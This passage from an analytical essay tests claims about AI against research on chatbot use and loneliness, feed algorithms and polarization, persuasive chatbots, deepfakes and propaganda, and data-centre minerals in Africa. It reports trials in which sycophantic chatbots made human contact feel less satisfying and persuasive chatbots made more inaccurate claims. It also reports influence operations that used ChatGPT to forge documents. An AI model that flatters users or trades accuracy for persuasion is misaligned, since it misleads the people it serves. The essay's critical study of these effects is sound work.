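Step 1 is easier to test, because researchers can ask people how lonely they are and whom they have seen. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran jointly. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

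By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers had no comparison group and could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season. People who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on it. Lonely people may talk to it more, so this finding does not show that ChatGPT makes people lonely.

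Two later trials did have a comparison group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, an app that simulates a friend, or playing word games. They found no significant overall difference in loneliness or relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said it affected their dealings with family and friends more, but this was their own impression.

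In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 American ChatGPT users install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person only from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met people in person more often and felt better supported. They did not work noticeably more or less, and their general mood did not change.

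This is the most direct evidence for step 1, and it is striking because most participants used ChatGPT for work and information rather than company. In Leo's terms, the chatbot had made many small encounters superfluous. Some participants said they had asked a relative for a recipe or discussed an idea with a colleague when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

The result needs some caution. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, and the people who stayed may have differed from those who left. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. They had also all agreed to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, and people who depend heavily on it might refuse that offer. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42 per cent of the two-week group described little or no change.

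Other trials have found that AI can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a series of studies by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), found that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. The benefit recurred over a week of use. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial at several universities, students with a wellbeing app saw their loneliness fall faster than students without it, and reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging.

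A person may still be better company than a chatbot over time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. However, participants had first met their human partners briefly in person, which may have given those partners an advantage.

These findings are more compatible than they seem, because the trials compare AI with different things (silence, YouTube, word games, a stranger, ordinary life) and the results vary with the comparison. A lonely student with nobody to call may feel better after an evening with a chatbot, while a student with a roommate and a lecturer nearby may gradually turn to them less. Leo's statement to the students that real encounter becomes superfluous assumes they have someone to encounter.

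### AI itself, its design or its heaviest users?

Leo blamed environments that are "structured to persuade", and trials that vary a chatbot's design partly support him. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity so that some versions joked, claimed feelings and sought a relationship, while others stayed cold and formal. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

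The friendlier versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to have an AI companion in future, even though people enjoyed them less over time. Nearly a quarter of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. People were most drawn to moderate warmth, and by the researchers' measure the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level. But after a month, people who used the friendlier versions were no more or less lonely or socially connected than those who used the formal ones.

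Flattery had a clearer effect on human contact. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they did not spend less time with other people. They became nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles and 55 per cent chose the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them. A company that gives its customers what they prefer would therefore build something close to what Leo described, even if nobody intended to isolate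 them.

A chatbot's design also matters for thinking, though its effect is hard to separate from that of users' choices. In Liu and colleagues' repeat experiment, people who used the chatbot mainly for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Bastani and colleagues have firmer evidence that design matters, because they also tested a version of GPT-4 that guided students through the work, and it did less harm to their exam results.

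The case against heavy AI use is weaker than many people assume. Fang and colleagues linked long conversations with AI to loneliness, but either could cause the other. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from giving it up, though people with older accounts did. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery had a greater effect on people with few social ties and found no evidence that it did. But trials of ordinary adults over a few weeks would probably miss severe harm to a few vulnerable users.

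Zhao and colleagues' result also complicates Leo's explanation. Their participants gave up some human contact mainly because the chatbot was useful, and one that never flattered them or tried to keep them talking might have replaced the same conversations. Better design could remove much of the persuasion Leo objected to, but people would still have less reason to ask each other for help.

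## Do AI and algorithms spread polarization, fear and violence?

Steps 3 to 5 of Leo's argument have uneven support. Experiments show that seeing more political hostility in their feeds makes people like their opponents slightly less, and seeing less of it has the opposite effect. The evidence that algorithms isolate people in bubbles is mixed. Chatbots can change political opinions substantially, but that is different from making people hate each other, and in some trials they helped groups agree. Studies from Germany and Russia link social media to attacks on minorities, mainly where people were already hostile. There is no comparable evidence for chatbots and synthetic media, so the claim that AI spreads violence is plausible but unproven.

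### Three technologies

When Leo spoke of "digital environments" and "simulation", he grouped together at least three technologies. Ranking algorithms choose among other people's posts. Persuasive chatbots write their own arguments and answer objections. Synthetic media show people and events that may never have existed. A ranking algorithm can spread hostility using only genuine posts, and a fake video can deceive someone whose feed isn't ranked. We can therefore learn little about one technology from evidence about another. Most research on polarization concerns ranking, which platforms were using long before ChatGPT.

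### How a feed comes to favour anger

Platforms such as X and Facebook order posts largely by predicted engagement. For each post, the software estimates how likely a user is to like, reply to, share or linger on it, then combines the estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

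Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected points, with one point for a like and ten for a reply. A post about road repairs in Yaoundé has an 8 per cent chance of getting a like from a given user and a 0.5 per cent chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. A post that calls English speakers traitors has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. The insult ranks higher despite being less likely to get a like, because a furious reply earns as many points as a friendly one, and this can happen without anyone at the company wanting it.

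In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each of 806 American users, plus the ten newest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users rated both sets in mixed order. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets to those in the other set.

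The researchers also tried ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts they already agreed with. A feed could therefore become less hostile and more like a bubble, whereas Leo expected bubbles and hostility to grow together.

### Do algorithms close people into bubbles?

Data from Facebook give step 3 some support. Academics working with Meta, Facebook's owner, studied political news among 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Liberals and conservatives were more separated in the news they saw than in the news their friends, groups and pages had posted, and more separated still in what they clicked on or shared. But only 20.6 per cent of users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The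 groups and pages that people had chosen to follow were also more one-sided than their friends, so part of the separation came from users' own choices.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds were conservative, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds. The algorithm also showed users of both parties more posts from activists on their own side, so Democrats might see more conservative posts but also more posts from the people who most dislike conservatives. It showed everyone far fewer posts from news organisations.

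*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Hossner, 2026) used test accounts that imitated users with particular views. TikTok generally recommended videos that agreed with an account's stance, but on American politics it leaned towards the opposite stance. Because the accounts did not belong to real users, the audit could measure only what TikTok recommended, not how the recommendations affect people.

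Some people may also meet members of other groups mainly online. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic and colleagues asked Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left Facebook thought less well of other ethnic groups afterwards than those who stayed. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed people's home areas were. By contrast, a 2018 experiment in the United States found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization, as Gauthier and colleagues note. In a divided country where neighbours mostly belong to the same group, digital life may provide some of the few encounters with people who are different, whereas Leo assumed that it replaces such encounters.

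### What hostile posts do to people's feelings

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports the clearest test of step 4. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had some political posts in their feeds. The users installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with opponents, and flagged any post with four or more.

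The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it pushed flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added extra ones to others', while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Everyone then rated supporters of the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the real warming could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four degrees. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

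The team inserted hostile posts that matched the user's own political views. Users became colder towards their opponents after seeing more of their own side's attacks, without losing contact with anyone. People learn distrust the same way in Nguyen's echo chambers, and this supplies the premise that Leo left out between steps 3 and 4. In this experiment, users learned distrust from other people, and the software determined how often they saw those people's posts.

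The experiment does not show that X's own algorithm was polarizing people, because the comparison groups were using it. The algorithm would contribute to polarization if it promotes hostile posts, as Twitter's did in 2023. But in Piccardi and colleagues' data, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, so ranking for engagement may favour political posts in general more than hostile ones in particular.

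*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested gentler changes on more people for much longer. It used five alternative rankings to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. One, for example, raised compassionate and well-reasoned posts and lowered insults, and another added stories from 95 credible news outlets with varied politics. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Trust in other people in general rose slightly, but the researchers found no effect on empathy with opponents or on support for partisan violence.

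This result is probably real, because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and the size of the change is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues had found. Without that support, the evidence would be weak, because the team tested ten main outcomes. Even if the rankings had no effect, the chance that at least one of ten independent outcomes would pass the usual 5 per cent test is about 40 per cent.

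The effect is also small. American affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the new rankings reversed roughly two and a half years of that rise. The rise began long before Facebook existed, so other causes started it. Six months of gentler feeds reduced polarization no more than one week of Piccardi and colleagues' stronger treatment did, though one might expect a larger reduction if a feed's effects built up steadily. This comparison is rough because the Stray team could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people scroll on their phones.

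### Why earlier experiments found so little

For several years, the best evidence suggested that social media feeds had little effect on polarization. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms but disliked their political opponents as much as before. In related trials, researchers removed reshared posts from some people's feeds and cut what others saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change measurably affected polarization, and removing reshares did not affect support for political violence either, Iyer reports. In the project's latest paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026)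 cut people's exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70 per cent, again with no measurable effect on attitudes.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram in order of time | 3 months, 2020 | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks, 2023 | No detectable change |
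| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X pushed down, or added | 1 week, 2024 | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms | 6 months, 2024–25 | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The results most likely differ because the researchers changed different things. Putting posts in chronological order changes several things at once, and the effects may cancel out. In the study by Guess and colleagues, Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones. Piccardi and colleagues removed only the hostile posts. They also studied people whose feeds were about one-third political posts. On Facebook in 2020, posts linking to political news were only 3.9 per cent of what American adults saw, so there was less political content for a change in the feed to affect.

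Gauthier and colleagues found another reason by testing the change in both directions. They randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely, for instance, to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it changed nothing, probably because it had introduced them to conservative activists whom they kept following afterward.

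Meta's participants had been using algorithmic feeds before 2020, so they too may have kept the effects after the algorithm was switched off. This would explain why their opinions did not change, but not why they disliked their opponents as much as before, because in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment affective polarization stayed the same even when the algorithm was switched on. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

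Meta also changed its algorithm during the study. From about the start of November 2020, it made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed to make untrustworthy news less visible, and these reduced users' views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent, according to University College Dublin. For part of their experiment, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

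Finally, all these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while their friends' feeds stayed the same. Changing everyone's feed might do more, since users would also write and share different things. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone on X switched to a chronological feed. In the model, the debate as a whole became less segregated, an effect that does not show up in surveys of individuals. Nobody has tested this prediction on a real platform.

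Most of this evidence also comes from the United States, which has two large parties. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* that most studies use people from the United States and Western Europe, and that the effects of social media probably differ elsewhere. They are planning a worldwide experiment. Until it has results, measurements of Americans' warmth towards Republicans are a poor guide to how a feed affects French and English speakers in Cameroon.

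### Chatbots that argue

Chatbots can persuade people when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move people by about 16 points, or more than 26 if they initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the change.

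The most effective method was to instruct the chatbot to supply many facts. Psychological techniques such as storytelling or appeals to a person's own moral values worked less well, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the common fear, which Leo expressed in his January message, that AI persuades by knowing each person intimately. When the team trained a separate program to pick the most convincing of several draft replies, a small model that anyone can download persuaded people about as well as one version of GPT-4o.

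The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. A rating system that human fact-checkers helped to validate assessed 466,769 of their claims and judged 16 per cent inaccurate on average, rising to almost 30 per cent under the most persuasive conditions. Claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing. More probably, the models ran short of true claims and continued with inaccurate ones. Listeners who take a long list of facts as a sign of truth would find these errors hard to notice.

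Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that for the American experiment they recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election and told them that the AI would try to persuade them. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points in Canada, where 1,530 people took part, and in Poland, where 2,118 did. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

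Political advertising, by comparison, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. But an advertisement reaches people who did not ask for it, whereas a chatbot needs someone willing to discuss policy for several minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and are unsure how many people would have such conversations unpaid. Findings also differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose sample was exceptionally large, found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

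Chatbots can also persuade people without polarizing them. Lin and colleagues' chatbots had their greatest effect on people who opposed the candidate, so any change in the distance between the two sides would be to narrow it. The danger for step 3 is that people may choose chatbots that agree with them. Conversations with a chatbot on their own side made participants slightly more loyal to their candidate, and the users in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial preferred a chatbot that agreed with them. Small effects of this kind might matter if millions of people settled on chatbots that shared their politics, but no experiment has tested this at that scale.

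### Chatbots that correct and mediate

The same persuasive power can work against the process Leo described. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. In a later study, which Waldron describes, the arguments worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments themselves, rather than any special respect for machines, seem to have changed people's minds.

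Conspiracy theorists are about as clear an example as there is of people cut off from reality in a self-referential circle, yet a chatbot led some of them part of the way out. This doesn't fit well with Leo's contrast between simulation and reality. But what a chatbot argues for depends on what its makers want. Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned.

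AI can also help people who disagree to find a common position. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question. The system drafted several statements that the whole group might accept and predicted which the members would rank highest. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 British participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

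So AI can weaken step 4 as well as strengthen it. Leo might still have mixed feelings about the Habermas Machine, because its users can reach agreement without talking to one another, and so without the encounter that dialogue involves. British volunteers discussing public policy are also very different from communities that have been killing each other, so it is unknown whether a mediator like this would help in Bamenda.

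### Fakes, advertisements and propaganda

Counting how many people saw a piece of synthetic media is much easier than measuring how it affected them. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views combined. Officials also released AI videos during the 2026 war, such as the Iranian embassy's clip of Jesus punching Trump, though that clip was mockery and could hardly have deceived anyone. A view only means that a clip played. The viewer may have believed it, laughed at it or scrolled past, and those who believed it may already have hated the enemy.

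Spending is an even rougher guide. Campaigns spent 187 million dollars promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterms of November 2026, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one of a speech that a Senate candidate in Texas never gave. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). More than 70 per cent of them did not disclose the use of AI.

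Groups linked to the Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the advertisements, but the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The advertisements may still have helped the Republicans, but they clearly did not decide the election. Older evidence also suggests modest effects. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment in which removing all political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements were aimed at each party's own supporters anyway. However, advertisements in 2020 did not contain invented speeches, and a deepfake could do more harm to its victim than an ordinary attack.

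Foreign propaganda can also be extensive without having much influence. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that had used ChatGPT, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. They also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The Iranians' AI-written social media comments got little attention.

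An official denial is evidence that a claim spread, but not that it made anyone more hostile. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and successful ones may be harder to detect. The people behind these campaigns wanted to cause trouble and used AI to save labour, which fits AFP's version of the speech better than the published text.

### From hostility to violence

Surveys and feed experiments are badly suited to testing step 5, because very few people who dislike their opponents ever attack one. If hostile posts drove one user in 100,000 to violence, a country with 30 million users would have 300 attackers, but a trial with 9,386 participants would probably include none. The finding that gentler feeds did not change average support for violence is therefore only weak evidence that hostile posts don't cause attacks. Economists have instead compared when and where attacks happen.

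In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied whether Facebook contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany after large numbers arrived in 2015. They measured how much anti-refugee content appeared on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. When it surged, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook than in similar towns where fewer did. Hostile towns might have more Facebook users, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at periods when Facebook or the local internet stopped working. The link disappeared during these outages. Because technical faults have nothing to do with how people feel about refugees, this is good evidence that Facebook itself contributed to the attacks.

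Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Russia in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019). VK, the country's main social network, spread first to cities that happened to have sent students to university alongside its founder, which allowed the researchers to estimate its effect. VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong. The effect was greater for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who shared a hatred find each other and act together.

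Together, these two studies are the best support for the end of Leo's argument, but they describe a different process. He imagined ordinary people slowly losing the habit of dialogue and becoming afraid, whereas in Russia social media made violence more likely where hatred was already common. Both studies measure the use of a whole network, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from ranking algorithms and how much from letting people post and organise.

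Mass violence can also occur without any of this technology. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive the extremist radio station RTLM in 1994 with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10 per cent of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts, which were the same for everyone in range.

The African case closest to Leo's fear is from Ethiopia. In the autumn of 2021, during the war between the government and forces from the northern region of Tigray, Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, and accused him of helping the rebels. Gunmen killed him outside his home that November. His son Abrham says he reported the posts and Facebook failed to act in time. He is suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts because they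 drew engagement. The High Court there ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. Meta says its rules forbid incitement and that it invests heavily in enforcing them. The posts may well have helped the killers choose and find Meareg, but one case cannot show whether he would have survived if Facebook had ranked posts differently.

Even the link from polarization to violence is disputed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find limited evidence that affective polarization, or dislike of the other side, leads to support for political violence. Americans' dislike of the opposing party has grown steadily for forty years without leading to civil war. Armed groups, weapons and a weak state, all present in Cameroon, probably matter more.

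None of the attacks in these studies depended on chatbots or synthetic media. A fake video could plausibly have the same effect as the posts about Meareg Amare, and viewers have little time to check it during a war. That risk is greater in a country with an armed conflict than the small average effects found in the United States suggest. So far, though, the argument for it relies on an analogy with posts that people wrote themselves.

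## How far is AI responsible for mining damage in Africa?

AI is responsible for a small but growing part of the damage. Data centres use very little cobalt, contrary to what AFP reported, and Africa mines only about 1 per cent of the world's rare earths. The clearest link is tantalum, a metal in the circuit boards of AI servers, because much of it comes from rebel-held land in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo.

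Leo blamed the digital revolution as a whole, which is easier to defend than blaming AI alone, because phones, laptops and similar devices use a third of the world's cobalt. But the only minerals he named were rare earths, and mining them has done far less harm in Africa than mining cobalt, copper, gold and coltan (the ore of tantalum).

### Why rare earths leave so much waste

The seventeen rare earths, which are used mainly in magnets, are scandium, yttrium and the fifteen metals called lanthanides. They are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but deposits worth mining are scarcer than those of most other minerals (Johnston, *Rare Earths*, US Geological Survey, 2026).

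Most producers start from hard rock or heavy sand. A plant crushes the ore, separates out the grains that contain rare earths, and treats them with hot acid or caustic soda to dissolve the metals. Separating the lanthanides from one another is harder, because they are so alike chemically that no simple reaction will do it. The plant stirs the solution with an oily liquid that takes up slightly more of one metal than of the next, lets the two liquids settle apart, and repeats this in tank after tank. Suppose each tank multiplies the ratio between two metals by 1.5. Starting from equal amounts, seventeen tanks would bring the ratio to nearly 1,000 to 1. Real plants can need hundreds of tanks, because they have to separate many metals and recover what each tank leaves behind.

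Processing rare earths uses large amounts of acid and alkali, which end up in salty or acidic waste water. Monazite, one of the main rare earth ores, also contains thorium and some uranium, so the waste left after processing it is radioactive. In southern China and Myanmar, miners extract rare earths from clay by pouring ammonium sulphate into holes in the hillside, and whatever they don't collect can run into streams.

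Little of this mining happens in Africa. Johnston estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025. The United States followed with 51,000, Australia with 29,000 and Myanmar with 22,000. Madagascar produced 2,700 tonnes and Nigeria 1,500. South Africa and Tanzania have sizeable reserves but no listed output. Burundi had a working mine at Gakara until its government halted operations in 2021.

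Developers have been building more African mines at Longonjo in Angola and Kangankunde in Malawi, and plan another at Ngualla in Tanzania. At Phalaborwa in South Africa, a company wants to recover rare earths from the waste heaps of an old fertiliser industry. Most of these countries would find it difficult to separate the metals at home. China banned the export of its processing technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the International Energy Agency (IEA) finds that planned refineries outside China are mainly in Malaysia and the United States. Separation, the dirtiest stage, will therefore mostly take place on other continents, but the mines will still leave pits and tailings (the ground-up rock left after processing).

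Rare earths are thus mainly a future risk for Africa. Taken literally, Leo's phrase refers to the wrong minerals, though he may have meant rare metals in general.

### What a data centre is made of

In a data centre, copper carries the electricity and much of the cooling water. The chips are made of silicon. Gallium goes into power converters, and rare-earth magnets turn the cooling fans and move the parts of hard drives. Lithium-ion batteries keep the servers running briefly if the power fails. The IMF (2025) also lists germanium, which is used in advanced circuitry.

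The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates how much of these minerals the growth of data centres would require in 2030, and compares that with world demand in 2024. The table shows these estimates alongside Africa's role in mining the minerals. The table's tantalum and cobalt figures come from Friedline (2026), in *Tantalum*, and Ewing (2026), in *Cobalt*, both for the US Geological Survey.

| Mineral | Use in a data centre | Data-centre growth in 2030, as share of 2024 demand | Africa's part in mining it |
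|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Cables, power systems, cooling | Up to 2% | Congo among the largest producers |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard drives | Over 3% | About 1% |
| Gallium | Power converters | About 11% | Little or none |
| Cobalt | Some backup batteries | No estimate | Congo alone about 73% |
| Tantalum | Capacitors on server boards | No estimate | About 85% |

The copper estimate for 2030 is 512,000 tonnes, or about 2 per cent of 2024 demand. The share of 2030 demand should be lower, because the world will use more copper by then. However, the estimate dates from April 2025, and companies have since raised their spending sharply. It relies on a forecast that data centres' electricity use would grow by about 15 per cent a year, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the actual rise that year at 17 per cent. Even twice as much copper would be only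 4 per cent of 2024 demand.

AI accounts for a larger measured share of demand for gallium than for any other mineral, but gallium has almost no connection with mining damage in Africa. China refines 95 per cent of it, mostly as a by-product of aluminium. Some of the aluminium ore comes from Guinea, but companies mine it for the aluminium and would do so even without demand for gallium.

On a rough estimate, AI could account for only a small share of Africa's rare earth mining. If data centres took 3 per cent of the 4,200 tonnes that Madagascar and Nigeria produced, they would use about 126 tonnes a year from the two countries combined.

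### Does the AI boom rely on cobalt?

In an AFP report published by Channels TV, the AI boom is described as "largely reliant on the extraction of cobalt", which AFP said was necessary to run data servers. But servers run on electricity, and a data centre's cobalt is mostly in its backup batteries, if those contain any. Cobalt makes some lithium-ion batteries more stable and lets them store more energy for their weight. That matters in a phone or a car, but much less in a building, where cheaper cobalt-free batteries are good enough.

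The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), from the industry's trade association, shows who does use it:

| Use of cobalt in 2025 | Thousand tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 113 | 41% |
| Phones, laptops and other portable electronics | 93 | 34% |
| Superalloys (heat-resistant metals for jet engines and turbines) | 20 | 7% |
| Batteries for grids and buildings | 6.2 | 2% |
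| Everything else | 44 | 16% |

The Institute gives no figure for data centres, but its numbers allow a rough upper estimate. If data centres had bought every stationary battery sold in 2025 and all the superalloys not used in aircraft, some of which go into gas turbines that power new data centres, they would have used about 15,000 tonnes of cobalt, or 5 per cent of the world's total. The Institute also says that AI is making device batteries larger. Attributing all of the year's growth in cobalt use for portable electronics to AI would add another 15,000 tonnes and bring its share to 11 per cent. The real share must be far lower.

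AFP also got some of the geography wrong. It reported that competition for cobalt, copper, lithium and coltan has fuelled the long war in eastern Congo. Coltan does come from the east, but the main cobalt and copper mines are around Kolwezi in the south, about 1,000 kilometres from the fighting. AFP's list omits gold, which pays for much of the violence. AFP was nearly right that Congo supplies more than three-quarters of the world's cobalt, though Ewing's revised figures for 2024 put the share just under three-quarters.

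### How copper connects AI to the cobalt mines

AI has a stronger link to those southern mines through copper. About 78 per cent of cobalt is mined as a by-product of copper, according to the IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute, so mining around Kolwezi depends heavily on the price of copper.

Congo banned cobalt exports in February 2025. *Congo copper exports up 10% last year as boom extends* reports that its cobalt shipments for the year fell by almost 80 per cent to 44,500 tonnes, while its copper exports rose by 10 per cent. If demand for cobalt had been driving the mines, they should have slowed down, but the amount of cobalt they dug up hardly changed because high copper prices made it worthwhile to keep going. Companies stored the cobalt they could not sell.

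A tonne of copper for a data centre contributes to the same pits and polluted rivers as a tonne for a car factory. Electric vehicles took about 2 per cent of mined copper in 2024, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), and the growth of data centres may need a similar amount by 2030. Power grids, buildings and ordinary industry use most of the rest.

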